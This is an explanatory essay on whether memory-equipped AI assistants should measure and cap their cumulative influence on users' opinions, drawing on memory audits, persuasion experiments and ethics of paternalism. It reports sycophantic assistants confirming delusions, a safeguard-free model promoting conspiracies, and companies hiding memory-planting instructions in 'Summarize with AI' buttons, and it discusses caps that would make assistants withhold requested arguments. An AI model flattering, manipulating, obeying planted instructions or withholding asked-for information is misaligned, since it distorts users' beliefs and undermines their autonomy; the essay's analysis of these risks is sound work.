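# Should AI assistants with memory track and cap their own influence on a user?

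## What tracking and capping influence would mean

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini used to start every conversation with no information about the user. Most now have persistent memory, which stores information about a user and brings it into later conversations. People ask these assistants about vaccines, elections and whether to leave a job, and an assistant that talks to the same person for months may gradually change what that person thinks. The assistant could in principle use that memory to limit its influence. It could compare a record of what someone thought in March with what they think in September, estimate how much of the change it caused, and hold back once its influence passes some limit.

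Tracking and capping influence is so far only a proposal, and no company appears to have deployed an assistant that estimates its influence on a user and acts on the estimate. The closest published work is *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026). Kanwal and Tran argue that preferences form and change through interaction with technology, so anyone trying to make AI systems serve human interests has no fixed target to aim at and has to govern how preferences change. One of their conditions, bounded influence, limits both the system's total effect on a person and its effect at each step. Both effects are measured against what would have happened under a baseline policy, which is a reference way for the system to behave.

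### How persistent memory works

A language model's weights and prompt determine what it writes. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and the prompt is the text the model receives when it is used. Persistent memory in today's main assistants changes the prompt but not the weights.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models misuse memories, describes how an assistant's memory works. The assistant extracts short statements about the user from a conversation, at each turn in some products and at the end of the session in others. It keeps them as a set, *M* = {*m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₙ}, where one *m* might be that the user is vegetarian. When the user later opens a new session and types a query, *q*, the software places the stored statements in front of it, so the model receives a single text, *p* = [*M* ‖ *q*], where the bars mean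 "joined to". The statements usually go into the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the user's first message. The model writes its answer from *p*, and its weights don't change. In this simple design, if someone empties *M*, the model's next answer is what it would be for a user with no stored memories.

The commercial versions differ in what they collect and when. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three designs for ChatGPT's memory. In 2024, ChatGPT saved notes during a chat, mostly on a strong cue such as the word "remember". In 2025, OpenAI added a background process that reads many past chats and writes up what seems useful, and in 2026 it rebuilt memory around a stronger version of that process. The new version updates its summary as time passes. For example, it changes a note that someone is going to Singapore in July to say that they went, once the trip is over.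 OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says possible sources include past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail.

Claude saves separate topics during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, and memory is on by default for its free and individual paid plans. Gemini can save facts at a user's request and consult past chats before answering, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Microsoft's Copilot merges related memories and updates outdated ones. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, makes unprompted suggestions and can use a detail that came up only once, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

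Researchers are also trying to store an assistant's memory of a user in the model's weights. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports that this kind of memory does well on recent material but loses facts as they age and fails to detect when a fact was never stored. A user or auditor who wants to check an assistant's influence can read memory kept as text, which *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls "visible and editable", but cannot read weights in that way.

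### What the assistants record

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what ChatGPT had stored about 80 regular users, mostly from Europe and the United States. The participants used their right under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT records, then donated them to the study. The records of 65 participants contained memories, 2,050 in all.

To find out who had started each entry, the researchers first searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". They found an explicit request behind only 84 entries, or 4%. ChatGPT had written the other 96% unasked. A keyword search will miss requests that are phrased unusually, so the true share of unasked entries could be somewhat lower, but a larger study also found few explicit requests. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used a language model to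 label 12,112 memories from 766 users and found signs of an explicit request in 0.6% of them.

Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the entries by the mental states they described, and checked a sample by hand. About 52% of the entries held psychological information about the user. One records a fear of failure over career decisions, another that the user wants to work on self-regulation. Desires appear in 73% of the psychological entries and beliefs in 11%. That puts beliefs in about 6% of all entries, even though the category is broad and includes values and a person's picture of themselves. The researchers' example of a belief entry describes a user who relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors are hard to reach.

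Some entries are also wrong. GPT-4o, this time acting as judge, rated 9% of them as weakly supported or unsupported by anything the user had typed, though some of those may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o never saw. In one case, a request for bands like Nirvana became a memory that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but if someone asked for the arguments in favour of a policy, the same kind of guess could wrongly record that they support it.

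These entries predate OpenAI's 2026 redesign, which draws on much more of the chat history, so the proportions may have changed. They suggest that an assistant's memory is a fair guide to a person's projects and wishes but not to their opinions, which it reflects poorly. Garimella's larger sample is even more mundane, with about 65% of the entries containing nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit.

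### Cumulative influence

Cumulative influence is the difference between a user's views after many sessions and what those views would have been without the assistant. The second half of that definition does most of the work. People change their minds all the time, because of the news, their friends or a rent increase, and an assistant that happened to be around has not thereby caused the change. Natural drift is the name for the part that would have happened anyway. The change that an observer can see is the sum of the two:

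observed change = natural drift + cumulative influence

Maya, a hypothetical user, talks to an assistant over 30 sessions about many things, including a local ballot measure. During that time, her support for the measure rises from 40 to 58 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Maya and the ballot measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Support at the start | 40 |
| Support after 30 sessions | 58 |
| Observed change | 18 |
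| Natural drift (estimate) | 6 |
| Support without the assistant (estimate) | 46 |
| Cumulative influence (estimate) | 12 |
| Influence cap | 10 |

The assistant is 2 points over the cap if natural drift is 6 points, but within the cap if natural drift is 9. Nobody can observe natural drift directly.

A change of 12 points spread evenly over 30 sessions is 0.4 points per session. Maya would not notice a change that small, and neither would a tester who read any single transcript. The assistant would reach the cap in session 25, and that conversation would look just like the 24 before it. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that safety work has concentrated on manipulation visible within one session, while persuasion spread across sessions is harder to detect.

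Under this definition, an assistant can influence a user whose view doesn't change. Suppose another user also starts at 40 and would have drifted to 46 alone, but stays at 40 because the assistant keeps agreeing with her doubts. The observed change is zero, but the cumulative influence is minus 6. This is entrenchment, influence that hardens a view or stops it from changing, and a tool that measured only changes in her view would not detect it. A cap should therefore apply to the size of the influence in either direction.

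The definition also leaves out several related concerns. Mitchell and colleagues sort the long-term effects of chatbots into four groups: socio-affective (emotional dependence and loneliness), cognitive (loss of skills through over-reliance), epistemic (effects on opinions, beliefs and goals) and clinical (harm to mental health and addictive use). Cumulative influence, as defined here, is epistemic. It can easily occur without the other kinds, and they can occur without it. A man who spends six hours a day with an assistant on spreadsheets may be dependent on it and still hold the political views he would have held anyway, while two short chats before an election might change the views of someone who hardly uses it.

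Manipulation is also distinct, because it means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning, however large or small the effect. The estimate for Maya would be 12 points whether the influence came from an accurate summary of a budget analysis she would never have read or from an invented statistic.

It is also 12 if a third party planted the material. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security researchers caught 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The instructions told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. Such an entry could bias answers for months in a direction the assistant's developer did not choose.

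### Estimating, disclosing and acting

The proposal contains three steps, and a person can accept one without the others.

A tracker would first estimate the assistant's cumulative influence on the user, topic by topic. For Maya, it would need her support at the start, her support now and an estimate of natural drift. It could get the first two by asking her or by inferring them from what she writes. Existing memory features would help little. Anthropic keeps politics and religious beliefs out of Claude's memory unless the user opts in, so by default that memory would hold no record of Maya's view of the ballot measure. OpenAI designed ChatGPT's newer memory to stay current, but a tracker needs old opinions as much as new ones. It could go back to the old chats, which usually still exist, but this would require a new system with its own store of political and religious opinions, which is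 much more than a small addition to existing memory.

Disclosing means showing the user the estimate. The nearest thing on the market is a feature for Claude users, which Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) described in July 2026. It summarises up to twelve months of chats by topic and pattern of use, and occasionally shows a question, such as what the user would like to keep doing without Claude. Users can also set quiet hours and reminders to take a break, and can dismiss both. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) likened it to the screen-time tools on phones, which seems right. Anthropic's *See your monthly recap* lists the contents, which include the busiest day, the peak hour, the number of conversations and a percentage for each theme. Such a page might show Maya that a tenth of her month went on local politics, but not that her support for the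 measure had risen by 18 points or that the assistant had probably caused 12 of them.

The last step is the influence cap itself, a limit on cumulative influence past which the assistant changes its behaviour. It could do several things at that point:

- tell Maya that it may have moved her on this measure, and by roughly how much
- put the best case against the measure next to the case for it when she next raises the subject
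- answer what she asks but stop volunteering opinions on the measure
- point her to other sources, such as the official voter guide or a newspaper that opposes the measure

An assistant that stops volunteering opinions leaves Maya's 12-point shift in place. One that presents the other side may push her back towards 46, which is also influence, and the tracker would have to count it. So whoever writes the rule has to decide whether the cap only limits further movement or also requires the assistant to reverse any excess. In Maya's case the choice is between leaving her at 58 and steering her down to 56, and the second sounds a lot more like meddling. The rule also has to cover what the assistant does when she asks for its opinion.

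Showing users the estimate and capping influence both depend on having the estimate, but a developer could do either without the other. It could also do neither, and run the tracker only to compare two versions of a model across many users. It could show Maya her figure and let her decide what to do about it. Or it could apply the cap without telling her, in which case she would find that her assistant said oddly little about one ballot measure and have no way of knowing why.

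### Four positions

Supporters of a cap hold that the assistant should try to influence Maya less once its influence on her passes 10 points, whatever caused the shift. Opponents reply that a cap would make assistants withhold accurate and useful information because it had persuaded someone. Some would limit only the means of influence, so that the assistant could not deceive Maya even to move her by 2 points but could reason with her honestly even if that moved her by 12. Others would show Maya the record and let her decide whether to set a limit and what it should be.

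## The case for a self-imposed cap

### Consenting to the total

Maya chose to have each of her 30 conversations, decided what to ask, and could have stopped at any time. By the earlier estimate, the conversations moved her 12 points on the ballot measure, and nobody asked her whether she agreed to that. Supporters of a cap can argue that agreeing to each conversation doesn't mean agreeing to their combined effect.

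Consent normally covers what a person knows about or could reasonably foresee. Each push of 0.4 points is too small to notice and hardly worth refusing, so Maya never gets to accept or decline the full 12. Asking her at session 30 whether she minds is also a weak test, because by then she is at 58 and thinks 58 is about right. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes a similar problem with personal data, called the "autonomy trap". Someone freely lets a company train AI on their data, but the resulting systems may later narrow their options in ways they could not have foreseen.

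Maya may not know that her view has changed. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) asked students early in a semester to rate their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Weeks later, students with clear views read a one-sided text, rated their belief again and then tried to recall their first answer. The researchers scored the answers on a nine-point scale, where low numbers mean a firm view. In the first experiment, students who read a text against their own view went from 2.23 to 4.02, but remembered having started at 3.58. They therefore remembered a change of 0.44 points when the actual change was 1.79, about four times as large. A second experiment gave almost the same result.

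The opposing text did not cause all of that movement. The researchers had picked people with firm views, who tend to give milder answers the second time anyway. In the first experiment, students who read a text that agreed with them also softened, by 0.42 points. On average, those students remembered no change.

A general warning might not help. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* reproduces the abstract of a 2026 experiment in which people wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of an issue. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most didn't notice. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference to the shift. So even if the settings told Maya that the assistant may influence her opinions, her 30 separate agreements would probably not amount to informed consent to their combined effect.

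The obvious objection is that people often accept cumulative influence they never agreed to. Nobody wants a newspaper to cap its influence on someone who has read it for twenty years. Maya's case does seem different, because her assistant answers her particular doubts in private, where rivals and critics can't see and challenge what it says as they can with a newspaper. But that difference doesn't fully justify a cap. If the problem is that Maya never agreed to the 12 points, telling her about them would address that at least as directly as stopping at 10.

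### Who is placed to see the total

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use. One example is concluding that a system is safe for long-term use because no sampled reply was unacceptable. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, so a reviewer could pass it. But over many sessions, the assistant keeps validating the same account and learns which explanations the user accepts.

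It is hard to say who would notice an assistant's influence on a user. The user may misremember their earlier views, and their friends may notice the change without seeing the conversations. Anyone can inspect a public social media post, but Li and colleagues point out that a tailored conversation may be visible mainly to the user and the provider.

Courts are badly placed too. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes how the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the law firm AWO tested UK law against four scenarios. In one, an AI companion gradually reinforces an ideology until the user's politics become more intolerant. Smakman concludes that the law offers no clear recourse for influence on opinion. Data protection rights would give the user general information about how a company processes their data, but not an account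 of how the assistant behaved in their case.

Only the assistant, if it has memory, and the company that runs it have the information needed to cap the assistant's influence on a user. The case for a self-imposed cap rests largely on this point.

Even an assistant that is well placed to see its total influence can't necessarily measure it. It still has to guess how much Maya's views would have drifted anyway, and if she divides her questions between two assistants, each has only part of the record. Storing her political opinions in the tracker would also create a risk. Li and colleagues want developers to study patterns over time, but they warn that this must not justify unlimited surveillance, and they ask for consent, limited retention and as little data as possible. The company usually has the old chats anyway, as a supporter of the cap might point out, but an organized table of someone's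 political views and how they respond to persuasion would be far more useful to a hostile government or a campaign than the chats themselves.

### Approval as a safeguard

A cap would be unnecessary if users who felt that an assistant was distorting their thinking complained, rated it badly or left, and the developer then fixed it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether this happens. It analyzed about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service.

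The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs become less accurate, their value judgments stop being their own, or their actions stop matching their values. This is rarely visible in a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for it. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of distortion. Over 95% of the ratings that the researchers compared with human ones were within one level.

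| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality (beliefs) | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | about 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | The user systematically hands moral judgments to the assistant | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | about 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of distortion, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind, compared with about 5% of those on society and culture and under 1% of those on software development. Although severe cases are rare, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with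 severe potential to distort a user's beliefs.

In the belief cases, the assistant agreed too readily more often than it made things up, which it seldom did. Users brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, the assistant confirmed it emphatically, and they built on the confirmation. In the action cases, users often asked for complete scripts, such as a message to a partner, and appeared to send them unchanged.

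In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having actually acted against their own values or judged by someone else's, and some of these users wrote things like "it wasn't me". But ratings stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Unlike a message they regret sending, a false belief gives people no reason to complain while they still hold it.

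Ratings matter beyond the individual user because developers have used human feedback to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking the answers it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones. This model's scores therefore didn't reflect users' apparent preference for such answers, but they did little to screen them out.

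According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, a 2026 study in *Science* found that 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more, were more likely to come back for them and often called them "objective". This suggests that users may not notice when an assistant is entrenching their views.

Supporters of a cap can cite Anthropic's conclusion that its safeguards may miss patterns that emerge over time because they work mainly on individual exchanges. Anthropic suggests that studying users across conversations could lead to safeguards that respond to sustained patterns. This supports building something like a tracker, which Anthropic could do, though it doesn't propose a cap.

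The study supports the cap less than it might seem to. It covers one company's product and measures potential for harm. Signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, although the researchers think these are underestimates because people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. The researchers also looked at each conversation in isolation. The sample contained a little over 1,100 severe belief cases, which could have come from 1,100 people once each or from 110 people ten times each. Repeated cases in the same people would be a much better reason to track an assistant's total influence on a user. Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated episodes compound because people end up in situations that reflect their distorted beliefs, but they didn't measure this.

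The study also measures something different from cumulative influence. An assistant that moved Maya 12 points with an accurate summary of the budget would be rated "none", while one that convinced her in a single evening that her neighbours were spying on her would be rated "severe", even if her view of the ballot measure didn't change. The study is good evidence that approval is a poor safeguard, and decent evidence that developers should look beyond single exchanges, but it provides little evidence on whether they should limit the amount of influence.

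### One system, many users

A biased human adviser does limited damage, partly because the next person's adviser has different biases. Suppose a million voters each consult a different adviser, whose bias pushes them about 2 points in a random direction. These independent errors mostly cancel, so the average push is typically about 2 divided by the square root of a million, or 0.002 points. If they all consult one assistant that pushes everyone 2 points in the same direction, the average push is 2 points, a thousand times larger. The true gap is smaller because real advisers share some biases and assistants don't push everyone the same way (a sycophantic one pushes people towards whatever they already think). But errors that would cancel among many advisers can add up when one system does the advising, a concern that Anthropic's constitution for Claude also raises.

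Around half of American adults used chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). A machine's bias can pass to the people who consult it. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. When the algorithm disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. *Artificial Influence* (2023) warned that AI could change mass opinion quickly by persuading millions of people directly, without waiting for them to persuade each other.

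This may be the most serious argument for limiting an assistant's influence, but it also exposes a weakness in the cap. Suppose that opinions on Maya's ballot measure follow a bell curve centred on the dividing line between yes and no, so that support is exactly 50%. An assistant then pushes everyone towards yes by δ standard deviations (SD, the usual spread of answers between people). Support becomes Φ(δ), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below δ. The curve is about 0.4 high at its middle, so for small pushes

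new support ≈ 0.5 + 0.4 × δ

A push of 0.05 SD gives 52% (0.5 + 0.02). If one SD is 25 points on Maya's scale, that push moves each person 1.25 points, while her cap of 10 points is 0.4 SD.

| Push to every voter (SD) | Points on Maya's scale | Support afterwards | Voters past a 10-point cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 52.0% | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 54.0% | none |
| 0.2 | 5 | 57.9% | none |
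| 0.4 | 10 | 65.5% | none |

If only half the voters use the assistant, and they resemble the rest, the 2-point gain in the first row shrinks to 1 point, which could still decide a close vote. In the last row, an assistant could turn an even split into almost two to one while staying within the cap for every user. Lowering the cap would help only if the tracker could measure very small shifts in one person, and to prevent the gain in the first row, the cap would have to take effect at about 1 point.

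Supporters can reply that a developer could limit the average shift across users instead. Averages are also much easier to measure. Suppose that natural drift varies between people by about 10 points. For Maya alone, that uncertainty is almost as large as a 12-point estimate. But if a developer compared 10,000 users with 10,000 similar people who had not used the assistant, the uncertainty in the difference would be about 0.14 points, and a shift of 1.25 points would be easy to detect. The hard part would be finding similar people, or randomly assigning who uses the assistant.

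A limit on the average effect has a flaw too, because opposite effects cancel out. If an assistant moved half its users up by 12 points and the other half down by 12, its average effect would be zero, but the town would be badly divided. Li and colleagues note more generally that an average can conceal a harmed subgroup. A developer would therefore need to monitor the spread of effects across users as well, or keep the per-user cap alongside the average one.

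The reply also changes the proposal from a cap on each user to a limit on average influence. A developer would enforce that limit by adjusting the model for everyone, perhaps before release. The assistant wouldn't need to change its behavior during Maya's conversation, and nobody would need to keep a permanent file on her opinions after the test. So the worry about scale is a good reason to measure and limit influence, but mostly not through a cap on each user.

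### Therapists, teachers, fiduciaries and undue influence

Society already restrains people who gain lasting influence over others, so supporters of a cap can fairly ask why an assistant should be exempt. But these restraints mostly concern whose interests the influence serves and how it works, and seldom limit how much influence a person has.

Therapists are perhaps the closest comparison. They talk to one person in private for months, hear about their fears and can easily become an authority. Sharma and colleagues cite the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who aimed to restore people's capacity to act on their own values instead of giving them new ones. A therapist who noticed a client adopting her politics would have good reason to hold back, which is very close to what an assistant would do under a cap. But clients go to therapy to change, usually with an agreed aim to judge the change against.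 A therapist can also avoid discussing a ballot measure and still do her job, which is harder for a general-purpose assistant when Maya has asked about the measure.

Teachers deliberately change what people think over years. Few people would want a biology teacher to stop once a pupil's view of evolution has moved 10 points. But we often expect teachers to be even-handed about contested politics, which resembles a cap that depends on the topic. We expect this partly because pupils are young and can't leave the room, whereas Maya is an adult who can close the app. Schools also have a curriculum that parents can read and argue about, and her assistant has nothing equivalent.

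A fiduciary, such as a trustee or lawyer, must by law act in another person's interests. *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, 2026) argues that courts could apply duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality to some relationships between AI systems and users. An older proposal to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" never took hold in law. Marks argues that platforms lacked a defined purpose, real delegation by users and vulnerability based on trust, whereas companies now cultivate all three by marketing AI systems as advisers and therapists. Whether the duties apply would depend on how a company markets and designs the system, how the system presents itself and how people rely on it. The company that deploys the assistant would owe these duties and could not disclaim them in its terms of service.

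In Maya's case, these duties would cover less than a cap would. The duty of loyalty would bar the company from exploiting her reliance or taking kickbacks. If a property developer paid for favourable answers about the ballot measure, the company would be in breach even if the answers moved her by only 1 point. But if the answers were competent and nobody gained from her shift of 12 points, it is hard to see which duty the company would have broken. The case for imposing these duties is also weaker for a general assistant that never claimed to be a political adviser than for a product sold as a therapist.

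The legal doctrine of undue influence comes closer to Maya's problem, because it deals with pressure that can build up within a relationship of trust. In English law, if someone makes a large gift that is hard to explain to a person they trust and depend on, a court may presume undue influence and require the recipient to show that the giver decided freely. But this doctrine also fits poorly, because it lets a court undo a transaction, such as a gift or a contract, and no court can set aside an opinion. Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, add that courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between humans, whereas an AI assistant is not sentient and pursues purposes that humans have defined. A court would have to decide whose influence it was examining, and the company may never have had a view on Maya's ballot measure.

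The doctrine suggests a practical step for an assistant when it reaches the limit. Recipients of such gifts often defend themselves by showing that the giver took independent advice first. An assistant can give Maya roughly the same protection by sending her to the voter guide and to a newspaper on the other side, without withholding anything she asks for.

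## The case against a cap

Suppose Maya's assistant reaches its cap in session 25, and in session 26 she asks for the best arguments for the ballot measure. In session 5 it would have given her all of them. If it now gives her fewer, the company that set the cap has decided for her that she has heard enough.

### Paternalism

Many people would call that paternalistic, though it isn't obvious that an assistant can be paternalistic merely by limiting what it says. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes a definition with three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting Z if:

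- Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy
- Y has not consented to this
- X's only reason is a belief that Z will be good for Y

Silence can be paternalistic, because an omission can interfere with someone's liberty. But an assistant that stops volunteering opinions is much like a friend who would rather not discuss politics, and such a friend doesn't interfere with Maya's liberty. The case is different when she asks for the best arguments and the assistant leaves some out because of her score. Dworkin's clear cases of interference include "withholding information that the person has a right to have", and Maya surely has a right either to the full answer or to know that it is partial.

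The second condition, lack of consent, is simpler to judge. A cap meets this condition if the company imposes it without asking Maya, but not if she sets it herself.

Supporters could use the condition about motive to answer the charge of paternalism. A company that caps its assistant to protect an election is acting for other people's sake, so it isn't being paternalistic towards Maya. But a per-user cap does little to protect elections, as the earlier example of an evenly split vote showed. The better arguments for such a cap are about Maya's own good, and they are open to the charge of paternalism.

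Philosophers have a narrower idea, epistemic paternalism, that fits the case more closely. Alvin Goldman wrote about it in 1991 as one person controlling what another gets to know in order to improve the other's beliefs, as when a court keeps certain evidence from jurors. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij later described it as interfering with someone's freedom to inquire as they see fit, without consulting them, for the sake of their knowledge or understanding.

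An assistant that trims its answers without asking Maya meets the first two of those conditions but does badly on the last. A judge who excludes evidence expects a more accurate verdict, but a cap makes the change smaller whether or not 58 is a better-informed level of support than 46. Supporters could say the benefit is instead that Maya's opinion remains her own. They would then have to explain why a view she formed from leaflets and neighbours is more her own than one she formed by asking questions.

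The best reply from the cap's supporters draws on what Dworkin calls soft paternalism. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody there speaks his language well enough to warn him. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. An assistant could do the same by pausing at 10 points, telling Maya roughly how far it has moved her, and continuing if she wants to. That largely answers the charge of paternalism, but the cap is then no longer a fixed limit, because Maya can always choose to go past it.

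### Correcting errors

A cap on influence applies equally to an assistant that corrects a mistake and one that spreads it. Opponents can cite experiments in which AI changed people's minds substantially and for the better.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. Some participants then had three rounds of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue them out of the theory. The others chatted with it about something else. In the first of two experiments, the arguments lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the effect was still there two months later. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims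 as true and none as false, according to *EXPERT REACTION*, a summary of the study by the science-news site Scimex.

Later effects have been somewhat smaller, averaging 0.45 SD across nine trials in a November 2026 review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg, as reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). If one SD is 25 points on Maya's scale, that is about 11 points. A typical conversation of this kind would use up her whole allowance.

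The influence also seems to come mostly from evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
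| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. The experiment could detect only differences of roughly half the standard effect or more, so warmth or length may still matter a little. But if most of the movement comes from relevant facts, a cap on movement would mostly restrict relevant facts.

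A cap would also prevent the most valuable changes. In a second experiment with a newer model, 23% of the participants who had started above the midpoint of the scale ended below it, compared with 1.5% after an unrelated chat. Participants in these studies started at about 80 on average, and someone at 80 has to move more than 30 points to get below the midpoint. A 10-point cap would leave them at 70, still fairly sure of something false.

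A cap can also stop an assistant from fully correcting a false belief. Suppose Maya's support for the measure is at 46 and the assistant has not yet influenced her. A leaflet then falsely claims that the measure would close the town library. Maya believes it, and her support drops to 31. She asks the assistant, which shows her the text of the measure, and her support returns to 46. The assistant's cumulative influence is now 15 points, because without it she would still be at 31. With a cap of 10, the assistant would have had to stop at 41. The other 5 points of the leaflet's effect would remain, because that effect counts as natural drift, which the cap does not limit.

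Supporters of a cap can reply that AI misleads people just as well as it informs them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue either for it or against it. With a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, which is not a significant difference. Participants rated the misleading arguments as stronger and the AI that made them as no more biased. If users can't tell which kind of influence they are getting, limiting both might be a sensible precaution.

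The same experiments suggest that a cap would also prevent a lot of useful correction. Arguments against the theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguments for it moved only 7% that far. A 10-point cap would cut each of these shifts by at least 30 points. This alone would reduce the average correction by at least 4.8 points (0.16 × 30) and the average misleading shift by at least 2.1 (0.07 × 30).

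A simple instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments did better. When Costello and colleagues gave it to the standard GPT-4o, the model's power to promote a conspiracy theory fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because it sometimes ended up refuting the theory it was supposed to promote. Its power to argue against one hardly changed, going from 12.9 points to 11.0.

If errors and corrections of the same size matter equally, a cap makes people's beliefs more accurate only when more than half of the influence it blocks would have misled them. That could be true of a very sycophantic assistant, but it seems unlikely for a reasonably accurate one answering factual questions. This objection is most convincing for such questions. Maya was wrong about the library, but it is much less clear what would count as a correction on whether the town should pay higher taxes for cheaper housing.

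### People who want to change

Some people use an assistant to change how they think. A man who grew up believing that therapy is for the weak might ask for help getting over that idea before his first appointment. If his view moves 30 points, the help has worked. A 10-point cap would make the assistant stop a third of the way there.

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt write in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that stopping AI from being persuasive is "neither a realistic nor desirable goal". They warn that rewarding models for leaving views unchanged could lead the models to prevent changes that users want. A cap is milder because it allows some change, but training an assistant to stay under a strict limit would encourage it to say as little as possible.

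Their alternative is to compare an assistant's influence with that of a good public discussion. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey randomly chosen citizens before and after they read balanced briefings, argue in small groups and question experts. Kroner Dale and colleagues had more than 4,000 Americans discuss topics from earlier polls with one of six AI models. The participants' views tended to move in the same direction as those of the people in the polls. Unlike some of the polls, the AI conversations didn't reduce partisan polarization, and the researchers suggest that sycophancy might be the reason. Agreement in direction doesn't prove that the models argued well, but few people would want to cap this sort of influence at 10 points.

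The objection is weaker than it first appears. People mostly want skills or knowledge from a tutor, and a cap on influence over political or religious opinions wouldn't interfere with teaching algebra. When someone does want to change an attitude, as the man with the therapy appointment does, the assistant could treat the request as permission.

That works well for him because he made up his mind before the assistant had influenced him. It works less well for someone like Maya. By session 25, she might ask for help overcoming her last doubts about the measure, and she might never have wanted that help if the assistant had not already moved her 10 points. A supporter could reasonably give more weight to early requests. But people often find out what they want to learn by talking to someone, and nobody thinks a student's interest in philosophy is suspect because a teacher sparked it.

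### What the assistant does at the cap

An assistant that has reached its cap still has to choose how to respond when Maya brings up the measure. It can stay silent, hedge or argue the other side, but any of these may also influence her.

Suppose her support for the measure is at 56 and would be at 46 without the assistant, so its influence is exactly 10 points. The assistant stops bringing up the measure. The county then publishes a higher cost estimate, which would have lowered her support to 40 if she followed the news herself. But she has come to rely on the assistant for local news, so she misses the estimate and stays at 56. The assistant's influence has risen from 10 points to 16 because it didn't tell her about the estimate.

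Hedging can be dishonest. If the assistant has strong evidence that the measure would lower rents, but tells Maya only that economists disagree, its statement may be true but still mislead her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists truthful but misleading assertions among the forms of deception. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also objects to deliberately vague answers. A cap that relied on such hedging would replace open persuasion with something closer to manipulation.

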